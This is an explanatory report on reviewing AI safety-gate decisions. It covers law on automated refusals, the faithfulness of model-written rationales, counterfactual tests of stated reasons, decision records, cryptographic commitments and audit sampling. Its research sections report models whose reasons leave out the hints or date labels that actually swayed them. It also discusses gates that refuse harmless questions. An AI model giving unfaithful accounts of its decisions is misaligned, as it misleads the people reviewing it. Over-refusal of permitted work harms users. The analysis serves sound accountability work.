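The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit, so it does not apply to a chatbot's answers. If an AI company refused to let a business pay its bills after using the service, it might owe that business a reason, but only for refusing those payment terms. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers some decisions about jobs and insurance. It could apply if an AI company rejected someone because of a background report from a consumer reporting agency. A simple check that a face matches a passport probably does not involve such a report.

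The main obstacle to applying the GDPR is usually the size of the effect. When a gate refuses the network administrator's question about her mail server, she can reword it, ask another model or read the published description of the flaw. A court would probably not find that the refusal affects her as much as losing a loan would. CK's phone contract shows that the sum of money can be small, but CK lost the whole contract rather than a single answer.

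A fully automated ban on a paying user, by contrast, probably falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, because guidance from European data protection regulators gives the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts and found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. An AI company could not avoid the article merely by having an employee click "confirm". The GDPR protects people, not companies, so the Argentine company Belo could not have used it to challenge its suspension even if it were European. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act might help a suspended business instead.

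Being refused access to a programme such as Daybreak falls between the two. The applicant keeps her ordinary account, but if she is a security researcher, she may lose paid work without the extra access. She would have to show how much the refusal affected her and that software alone made the decision.

Even the administrator has the right to ask the AI company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, however small the effect of the decision. The data may include her prompt and any flag attached to her account. The company does not have to explain the logic of a minor automated decision, but she might learn from the copy that a classifier had labelled her question as an attack.

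Article 86 does not apply to any of the three decisions, because Annex III does not list general chatbots, account bans or access programmes. Annex III also excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a live selfie check. The same model can still fall under Article 86 in another use. If a bank used Claude to assess loan applications, and the model advised against lending to the administrator, she would eventually have the right to ask the bank to explain the model's role.

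## Whether reasons written by a model show why it decided

A lender that scores loan applications by adding up points can work out how much each factor contributed to the score. A company that uses a language model to approve or refuse AI outputs has no such breakdown. It has the reasons the model wrote, but these are more output from the same model and may be wrong about what led to the decision. A customer who wins the right to an explanation could therefore receive a fluent one that gives the wrong cause.

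### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that anyone can download and run. Older classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the rule that the human labellers applied. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the new classifier takes the rule as input each time, so a developer can change the rule without retraining the model.

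The developer writes a policy with definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples. The model receives this policy and the content to judge, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers in the format the developer chose. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a sample answer with the verdict, the number of the rule, a confidence level and a one-sentence rationale: "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing." The model therefore produces longer reasoning before the verdict and a short rationale after it, and a user who gets a notice would probably see only the short rationale.

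In one internal test, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the tool OpenAI uses internally. Accuracy on individual verdicts can be much higher than these scores. With five policies, for example, a model that got each verdict right 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time, assuming independent errors. On ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries, the two versions had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 79.3% and 79.9%.

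OpenAI says that small classifiers are faster and cheaper than reasoning models, and that one trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. It therefore uses small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews, much like the two-stage check in Claude Code. Even so, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing in some of OpenAI's 2025 launches.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the developer supplied.

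### Faithful and plausible reasons

A rationale is faithful if the factors it names are the ones that produced the verdict, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. The navy pilot who slowed down for cloud but said it was because of the gap between the aircraft gave a plausible but unfaithful reason. A clumsy rationale that cites the wrong rule can be faithful if the model applied that rule.

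A model may leave out something it relied on even when it writes its reasons before its verdict, and reasons it writes afterwards may still describe the cause of the verdict correctly.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealGuard*, compared guard models, which are trained to judge whether requests and answers are safe. The table shows three of similar size, including the researchers' own model, RealGuard. RealGuard reasons in internal numbers instead of words, and a smaller model uses those numbers and the conversation to write an explanation when an auditor asks for one.

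| Guard model | When it writes reasons | Time to verdict | Extra time for reasons | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | Before every verdict | 792 ms | None | 83.95% |
| ThinkGuard | After the verdict, if needed | 38 ms | 1,453 ms | 78.55% |
| RealGuard | After the verdict, if needed | 57 ms | 245 ms | 84.91% |

The third design could save a lot of time for a company that needs reasons for only a few disputed cases. But Liu and colleagues' finding that up to 87.73% of RealGuard's explanations were acceptable relies on another language model's judgment. This is mainly evidence that the explanations are plausible, and a plausible explanation can still leave out the factor that led to the decision.

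### Influences that models leave out

Researchers can measure faithfulness more directly by adding an influence they control. In 2025 a team at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the team checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models' reasoning was often incomplete even though it came before the answer.

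*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on models acting as judges, a task closer to a gate's. Six models chose the better of two answers and gave a reason. The researchers added an invented label to each answer, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers.

On factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, in favour of whichever answer had the recent date. None of its reasons mentioned dates. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its reasons didn't mention dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons on the factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. In a similar experiment, *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that model judges instead cited qualities such as clarity,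 fluency or completeness.

The results show that an auditor could read every rationale from a biased judge and find no trace of the bias. However, these judges are older models that were told to give their choice before their reason, so they may have written many of the reasons to fit a choice they had already made. The results therefore don't show how often this happens in today's gates.

Recording evidence before making a decision may help. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed judges pairs of summaries with true labels, false labels or no labels. They found that false labels could change a judge's explanation as well as its choice. The judges became much less sensitive to labels when they had to record evidence for each criterion, with quotations, before scoring and could not then edit these notes. A gate could similarly list the relevant facts before applying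 a rule, though a reviewer would still have to check whether the list left anything out.

### What models can predict about themselves

Models might have information about their own decisions that their written reasons leave out. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and their paraphrases. Each model then received the same request in a new conversation, with no record of its prediction. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

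| Model | All requests | Requests it usually answered | Requests it usually refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The last two columns cover only borderline requests, where the model's behaviour varied between attempts or wordings. The predictions were least accurate for these requests, and appeals are likely to involve many of them.

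The models could also have achieved their high overall scores without self-knowledge. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm. The models refused almost none of the requests at the middle level and 57% at the level above it. If they answered everything at the two lowest levels and refused everything at the highest, an outsider would have been right about 93% of the time by predicting a refusal for the top two levels and an answer for the rest. The study also tested only whether models could predict the verdict, which a model can do without being able to say what causes it.

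Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, came closer to testing whether models know what causes their behaviour. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and trained each to predict the other's behaviour from the same evidence. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the results gave no sign that either had private knowledge of itself.

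*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. For every model in the study, a second model predicted the first model's answers to related questions better when it could read the first model's explanations. The explanations seemed to contain information that an outside observer lacked. The two studies used different tasks and models, so both results may be right. But even if explanations are informative on average, a person appealing a decision needs to know whether the particular explanation they were given is correct.

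### Testing one stated reason

A reviewer can test a rationale by changing only the factor it names, rerunning the case and checking whether the verdict changes. Suppose a gate built on gpt-oss-safeguard refused the network administrator's question about her mail server, which she had sent with a server log attached. The gate's rationale was that she had asked about a newly published flaw that many servers still had.

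A reviewer at the company runs the original request 30 times, because the model may not always give the same verdict. The reviewer then replaces the new flaw with one that software makers fixed ten years ago and changes nothing else. As a control, the reviewer makes an edit of similar size that should not matter. Finally, the reviewer removes the log. The results below are invented.

| Version of the request | Refusals in 30 runs |
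|---|---|
| Original | 28 |
| New flaw replaced with an old one | 27 |
| Name of her employer changed | 28 |
| Server log removed | 2 |

The log affected the decision far more than the age of the flaw, which made almost no difference. The rationale was plausible, since a cautious policy might well treat new flaws differently, but it misled the administrator about what to argue. She should explain that the log recorded somebody else's attack on her server. The company should also check how its gate handles attachments.

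A negative result like this one does not prove that the factor never matters. If the new flaw and the log were each enough to cause a refusal, replacing the flaw would change nothing while the log was still there. Only the last row makes this unlikely, because it shows that the gate nearly always approved the question about the new flaw without the log.

If the old flaw had instead led to only three refusals, and the control still to 28, the result would have supported the rationale by showing that this edit affects the verdict in this case. The flaw's age might still be only one of several causes, and it might be a bad reason to refuse. The edit could also have changed something else, since an old flaw is usually better known as well as less dangerous. A small difference, such as a fall from 28 refusals to 24, could easily be due to chance with 30 runs each.

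Karvonen and colleagues used this method to explain real behaviour. The model Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts when two values in the code were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "hooked on being accepted", but kept it a comedy when the researchers changed the phrase to "love being accepted". Few reviewers would think to test such a phrase, so checking only the stated factor can miss the real cause.

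In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), models chose between short profiles and said what was missing from one they had rejected. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B rejected a film and said its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change its choice, so the added length alone does not explain the switch.

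In one version of the experiment, with about 380 cases, the missing fact moved the model to the rejected option in 25 cases where the irrelevant sentence did not. The reverse happened in seven. The stated reasons therefore seemed to matter somewhat, though in most cases the two edits had the same result. In a version with more options, an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected profile than to one the model had not mentioned. Without a control, a reviewer could mistake the effect of adding text for proof that the stated reason was true.

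The software that counts the verdicts needs checking too. An early version of Rastogi's program sometimes recorded a model's choice as the option it had just rejected. This error occurred in 17.1% of the responses he could check, and would have produced six statistically significant results instead of four.

The test is cheap enough to use on appeals. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each investigation, which typically tried 5 to 15 edits. At that price, testing the 200 appeals against gate A in the earlier example would cost $200 to $400, and testing all 10,000 refusals would cost $10,000 to $20,000.

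Users can rarely run this test themselves, because sending 120 versions of a refused question looks like an attack on the safeguards. The company could run it for them or give an independent auditor access to run it.

### Whether human reasons are any better

People also give reasons that did not cause their decisions. Rastogi cites an experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters then handed them the one they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed, and the rest explained a choice they had not made.

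Human officials' written reasons may also fail to show why they decided, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a model. Strandburg argues that the law never depended on officials reporting their thoughts accurately. A written reason commits the decider to a ground that someone else can check. For example, a gate's written reason for a refusal might be that an administrator asked for working attack code. If a reviewer reads her question and finds that she did not, the refusal has no valid basis, whatever went on inside the model.

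This is a good reply when the rule is clear and the reviewer has the facts. In Rastogi's experiment, about 32% of the specific complaints that a profile lacked something were false, because the profile contained it. Anyone could find these errors by reading the profile.

A reviewer can also check whether the verdict follows from the rationale. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *ConsisGuard* that guard models sometimes describe a request as harmful in their reasoning and then label it safe, or describe it as harmless and then label it unsafe. They reduced these errors by training a model on examples in which the reasoning applied the policy correctly and the verdict followed from it. This training makes rationales easier to review, but a rationale can pass both checks and still leave out the real cause of the verdict.

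The reply is weaker when the rule is vague. A judge can plausibly praise almost any writing as clear or fluent, so checking that reason against the text will seldom show that it is false. The reply also fails when the complaint is about unequal treatment, as with the imaginary judge who cited a lack of remorse only for Black defendants. The labelled answers raise the same problem, since each reason may be defensible even when the outcome depends on the date.

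The reply also does not help people who need to know what to change. These include the company's own engineers, who will adjust the wrong part of the gate if they rely on an unfaithful reason.

A court can question an official about an earlier decision and compare the answers with other evidence. A model can also answer follow-up questions, but it generates new text to do so, and Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest this text may be no better informed about the earlier decision than another model's guess. One model may make a million decisions a day, so a hidden influence can affect far more people than one official's prejudice.

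A company that still has the same version of a model can easily have it decide the same case 30 times with no memory of the earlier attempts. A reviewer cannot do this with a human official, so the company can test a model's reasons more strictly than anyone could test an official's.

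## What a decision record must hold for a later review

A later review depends on what somebody stored before anyone complained. A company can rerun a disputed request 30 times only if it still has the request, everything the user attached and the same version of the gate. Researchers cannot use the EU's public database to judge a social network's removals because the database does not contain the removed posts.

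### Reviewing the whole process

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that explaining a model supports too narrow a form of accountability. People also choose what the model is for, which data it learns from and what happens after each output. A mistake in any of these choices can cause a bad decision even if the model works as designed.

The paper borrows its approach from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public officials. They generally ask whether the official followed a proper process, not whether the decision was right. For example, the official must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, but has no general duty to give reasons. A court can apply the same test to an automated decision without understanding how the model works, by looking at which factors the designers selected, what data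 went in and what came out.

Cobbe and her co-authors divide the process into four stages. The last column shows how each stage applies to the gate that refused the network administrator's question about her mail server.

| Stage | Records to consider keeping | Example for the refused question |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, impact assessments, contracts with suppliers | Why the company chose to refuse some harmless questions as a safety margin |
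| Model building | Sources of data, choices about labels, test results, rejected alternatives | Whether the training examples included defenders' server logs |
| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, versions, times, how the company communicated the decision | What the gate received and what notice she saw |
| Investigation | Audits, their findings, later changes, what the company disclosed and to whom | Whether an earlier audit had found the same fault |

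Different people need different parts of the decision record. The administrator needs to know which rule the gate applied, while a regulator may care more about the impact assessment. The paper therefore recommends records that are relevant to the person receiving them, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. It advises against storing everything, because reviewers can't find what matters in a huge archive and the archive becomes a risk if it leaks or the police seek access to it.

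Records also have to show what happened, since practice often differs from the official procedure. A manual might say staff consider every appeal carefully, while the timestamps show they spend four seconds on each.

The framework deliberately leaves the choice of records to the organisation responsible for the system, so a company can omit whatever might embarrass it. Its focus on process also suits some complaints better than others, because a company can follow its procedure perfectly and still refuse a harmless question. To judge whether the administrator was right, a reviewer needs her actual words.

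### A record of one refusal

The sample below is invented. The gate scores each request between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be harmful, and refuses any request that scores at or above a threshold.

| Field | Sample entry | What a reviewer cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and time | 48213; November 3, 2026, 21:14 | Whether the refusal happened, and which rules were in force |
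| Input | Her question, the attached server log and the chatbot's standing instructions | Whether the request was harmless |
| Output | None; the gate acted before the model answered | Whether she received part of an answer |
| Gate version | 7.2 | Whether a rerun uses the same gate |
| Policy version | 31, approved by the head of safeguards on October 20 | Whether the gate had the right rules, and who answers for them |
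| Score and threshold | 0.83; refuse at 0.80 | Whether the case was borderline |
| Settings and random seed | Standard settings; 90417 | Whether a different result on a rerun is due to chance |
| Verdict and reason code | Refused; "cyber" | What the gate decided, and under which heading |
| Rationale | "Asks about a newly published flaw that many servers still have" | Which ground the gate gave, so that someone can test it |
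| Notice | "This request could enable cyber harm" | What she knew when she decided whether to object |
| Override or appeal | Complaint on November 4; a reviewer reversed the refusal on November 9 | Whether anyone corrected the mistake, and how long it took |

An incomplete record can be worse than an obvious gap. If the company had stored the question but not the attached log, a reviewer would rerun the question alone and see the gate approve it nearly every time. The reviewer might conclude that the refusal was a fluke and close the case, but the gate would keep refusing other people who attached similar logs. Cobbe and her co-authors also warn that incomplete records can make a problem appear to lie in the wrong place.

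The version fields matter most when a complaint arrives late. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, with the complaint reaching the bank's risk team months later. The team needs to find out which model version was answering customers on the day of the recommendation, which prompt template and settings it used, and whether anyone had approved an emergency change. In many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails.

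Their remedy is an audit trail, a chronological record of technical changes and the people who approved them, built so that any later alteration can be detected. The trail records prompts and safety policies as numbered versions. A decision record can then give the version number in place of the full text, so the company stores the text of policy 31 once instead of copying it into every record.

In a second imagined case, a hospital where doctors use an AI system to draft notes notices a cluster of patients whose follow-up care was late. The hospital would need to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with few changes. It could work this out only from many records together, so every record needs a field for human edits. A gate's override field is useful for the same reason. If staff reverse half of the "cyber" refusals that involve attached logs, the company has found a fault in the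 gate.

The record of an approval needs the same fields as the record of a refusal, plus the output or action that the gate let through. For the force-push described earlier, the input field would matter most, because it holds the user's instruction.

### Why a rerun may give a different verdict

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same gate can refuse a borderline request on one attempt and approve it on the next. If it refuses a certain request 70% of the time, a single rerun has a 30% chance of contradicting a correctly recorded refusal. A reviewer can learn much more from 30 reruns. If the gate approves the request all 30 times, its refusal rate for that request is very probably below 10%, so either the original refusal was a rare event or something has changed since.

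Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, describe this problem in the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 residence permits a year. The lottery's software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check the winners. Kroll and colleagues propose generating all the random choices from one short number, the seed, and recording it. Part of the seed should come from outside the decider's control, so that the decider can't try many seeds and keep the one that gives the result it wants.

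A seed may not be enough to reproduce a large language model's output. The hardware often processes requests in groups, and small rounding differences between groupings can change a word and then everything after it. A reviewer should therefore compare rates over many runs rather than expect an exact replay.

Companies also keep changing their automatic checks. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August, for example, so a question it refused in June would probably pass now. That would show that Anthropic no longer wants to refuse the question, but not that the June classifier had misapplied the June rules. To check that, a reviewer would need the June versions of both the classifier and the policy.

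Keeping an old classifier takes little storage; one with ten billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 20 gigabytes. But the company also has to keep software and hardware that can run it, and a company that rents its classifier may lose access when the supplier retires the model. Cobbe and her co-authors recommend arrangements that let a customer audit its suppliers or compel them to provide information.

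Finally, the gate may have used information from outside the request, such as search results, the user's earlier conversations or a file. The record must include a copy of this material as it was when the gate used it. A link is not enough, because the file or web page may change later.

### Committing to a rule without publishing it

The company writes the record itself, so it could rewrite even a complete one after a complaint. Publishing every policy and decision as it happens would prevent this, but would also expose private questions and help attackers. Kroll and colleagues propose a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a document in a sealed envelope.

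To make a cryptographic commitment, the company computes a short string from a file and a secret random key. It publishes the string and keeps the file and key private. Nobody can work out the file from the string. When the company later reveals the file and key, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the string matches. Finding a different file and key that produce the same string is practically impossible, so the company cannot swap the file.

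Here is how it might work for the administrator:

1. On October 20, the company publishes a commitment to policy 31, the gate's software and the threshold of 0.80.
2. On November 3, it commits to her request and to the verdict, and gives her a copy of both strings.
3. After she complains, it opens all the commitments for an independent auditor.
4. The auditor checks that the files match the strings, then runs the gate on her request.

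The auditor would know that the company had not lowered the threshold just for her or invented a stricter rule afterwards. The company would use the same policy commitment for every user that day, so the auditor could also check that everyone faced the same rule.

A zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, would let the company show some of this without opening any commitments. The company could prove that the committed policy, applied to the committed request, gives the committed verdict, and that the verdict would have been the same if the administrator had worked for a different employer. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some uses, and proving each step of a large language model's calculation a million times a day would take an enormous amount of computation. Using commitments and having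 an auditor open a few of them takes much less.

Commitments can show that a company applied a rule consistently, but not that the rule is a good one. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory results. A company can also lose or destroy the key to a commitment, in which case the auditor would know that something was wrong without knowing what it was. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the authorities could punish this and assume the worst about the missing file, as courts may when someone destroys evidence.

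The hardest gap to close is the case that never enters the log. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a standard format for refusal records that outsiders can verify. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing as a standard. An early version cites the Grok incident of January 2026. According to Kamimura, the system generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that moderation was working, and outsiders could not check. The format links every attempt to an outcome, includes a completeness check and protects privacy with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a text. The draft states, however, that the format cannot prove that no unlogged generation occurred. A user with a receipt could expose a missing refusal, but someone who obtained a harmful image has no reason to report that it is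 missing from the log.

### What the AI Act requires companies to log and keep

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it operates. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. They need not include inputs that produced no match, so an auditor looking for missed matches might have nothing to examine.

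Developers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Both periods can be longer if the system's purpose requires it, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can override them.

None of these duties applies yet. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the starting dates as December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Articles 19 and 26 are in the same deferred part of the Act. Even then, the duties will not cover an ordinary chatbot's refusal, because that is not a high-risk use.

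The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also lets the Commission's AI Office order some companies to keep data and documents. This power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of a very large search engine. The office can use it only to check compliance with the AI Act, so it could not order a company to keep a record of a refusal just because the user disagreed with it.

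However, under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, a company should hold only the personal data it needs, and a related principle limits how long it may keep them. People's prompts can contain medical histories, passwords and other people's secrets. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for deciding how long to keep logs.

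Article 12 does not expressly require logs to include the full text of each prompt, so a company might comply by recording only times, versions, verdicts and hashes. That would protect users' privacy, but a reviewer could not tell from such a log whether a refusal was right.

A six-month retention period may also be too short for appeals. Under the Digital Services Act, a user has at least six months to complain to a platform and can then go to an outside body, which may take another 90 days. If an AI company offered the same rights but deleted its records after six months, some users would still be entitled to a review after the records needed for it were gone.

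A company could reduce the conflict by deleting most full texts early, keeping hashes and codes for longer, and freezing the whole record when someone appeals. The administrator could then supply her own copy of the question, and the hash would confirm it was genuine if every character was unchanged. This would not help a stranger harmed by a wrong approval, because the stranger never had a copy. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes a cryptographic system with "accountable deletion", which could help a company show that it had deleted data under its rules rather than to hide a mistake.

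### Storing one million decisions a day

The estimates below assume that a request and its answer together take 20 kilobytes (about 5,000 tokens), the other fields take 1 kilobyte, and hashes and keys add about 0.1 kilobyte where the company uses them. They also assume that the gate refuses 1% of requests, the company keeps records for 183 days, and storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

| What the company keeps | Each day | After 183 days | Monthly cost by then |
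|---|---|---|---|
| Full text of every case | 21 GB | 3.8 TB | $77 |
| Hashes in place of all text | 1.1 GB | 0.2 TB | $4 |
| Hashes for every case, plus the text of all refusals and a random 1% of approvals | 1.5 GB | 0.3 TB | $5 |

Records for coding agents need more space because the sessions are long. If every record contained a 400-kilobyte session, a million checks a day would add about 400 gigabytes daily, and storage would cost nearly $1,500 a month after 183 days. The company could avoid most of that by storing each session once and noting where in it each check occurred.

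Backups, security and staff would cost more than the disks, but a company that can afford a million model decisions a day can also pay to store them. Privacy is therefore a much better reason than cost to keep less data.

The mixed option preserves the evidence for every refusal but loses the text of 99% of approvals. In the case of the colleague with the missing code, there would be only a 1 in 100 chance that the company still had the text it needed to judge what happened. The random 1% is useful instead for estimating how often the gate approves something harmful.

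### How many approvals an auditor has to check

Let *p* be the share of approvals that are wrong. The chance that a random sample of *n* approvals contains no wrong ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must equal 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 divided by *p*.

The false negative rate, by contrast, is the share of harmful requests that the gate approves. To convert between the two figures, an auditor needs to know how many requests are harmful. The table assumes that 1,000 of the day's million requests are harmful, that the gate approves 990,000, and that checking each approval takes two minutes.

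| False negative rate | Wrong approvals a day | Sample needed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | About 5,900 | 198 hours |
| 10% | 100 | About 29,700 | 989 hours |
| 1% | 10 | About 297,000 | 9,886 hours |

If the gate approved 10% of harmful requests, an auditor checking 1,000 approvals a day would need about a month to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong approval. Finding one would show that the gate misses some harmful requests, but would give only a rough idea of how many. Estimating the miss rate to within half its value would take about five times as many checks. If reviewers recognised only half of the wrong approvals, both samples would have to double.

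The score field can make the search much shorter. Suppose half of the 100 wrong approvals are among the 9,900 approvals with the highest scores, just below the threshold. One in 198 of those would be wrong, and the auditor would need to check only about 590 of them, which takes 20 hours. The auditor would still need a random sample of the rest to find harmful requests that the gate had scored as clearly safe. Keeping the full text of the 9,900 highest-scoring approvals would add about 0.2 gigabytes a day.
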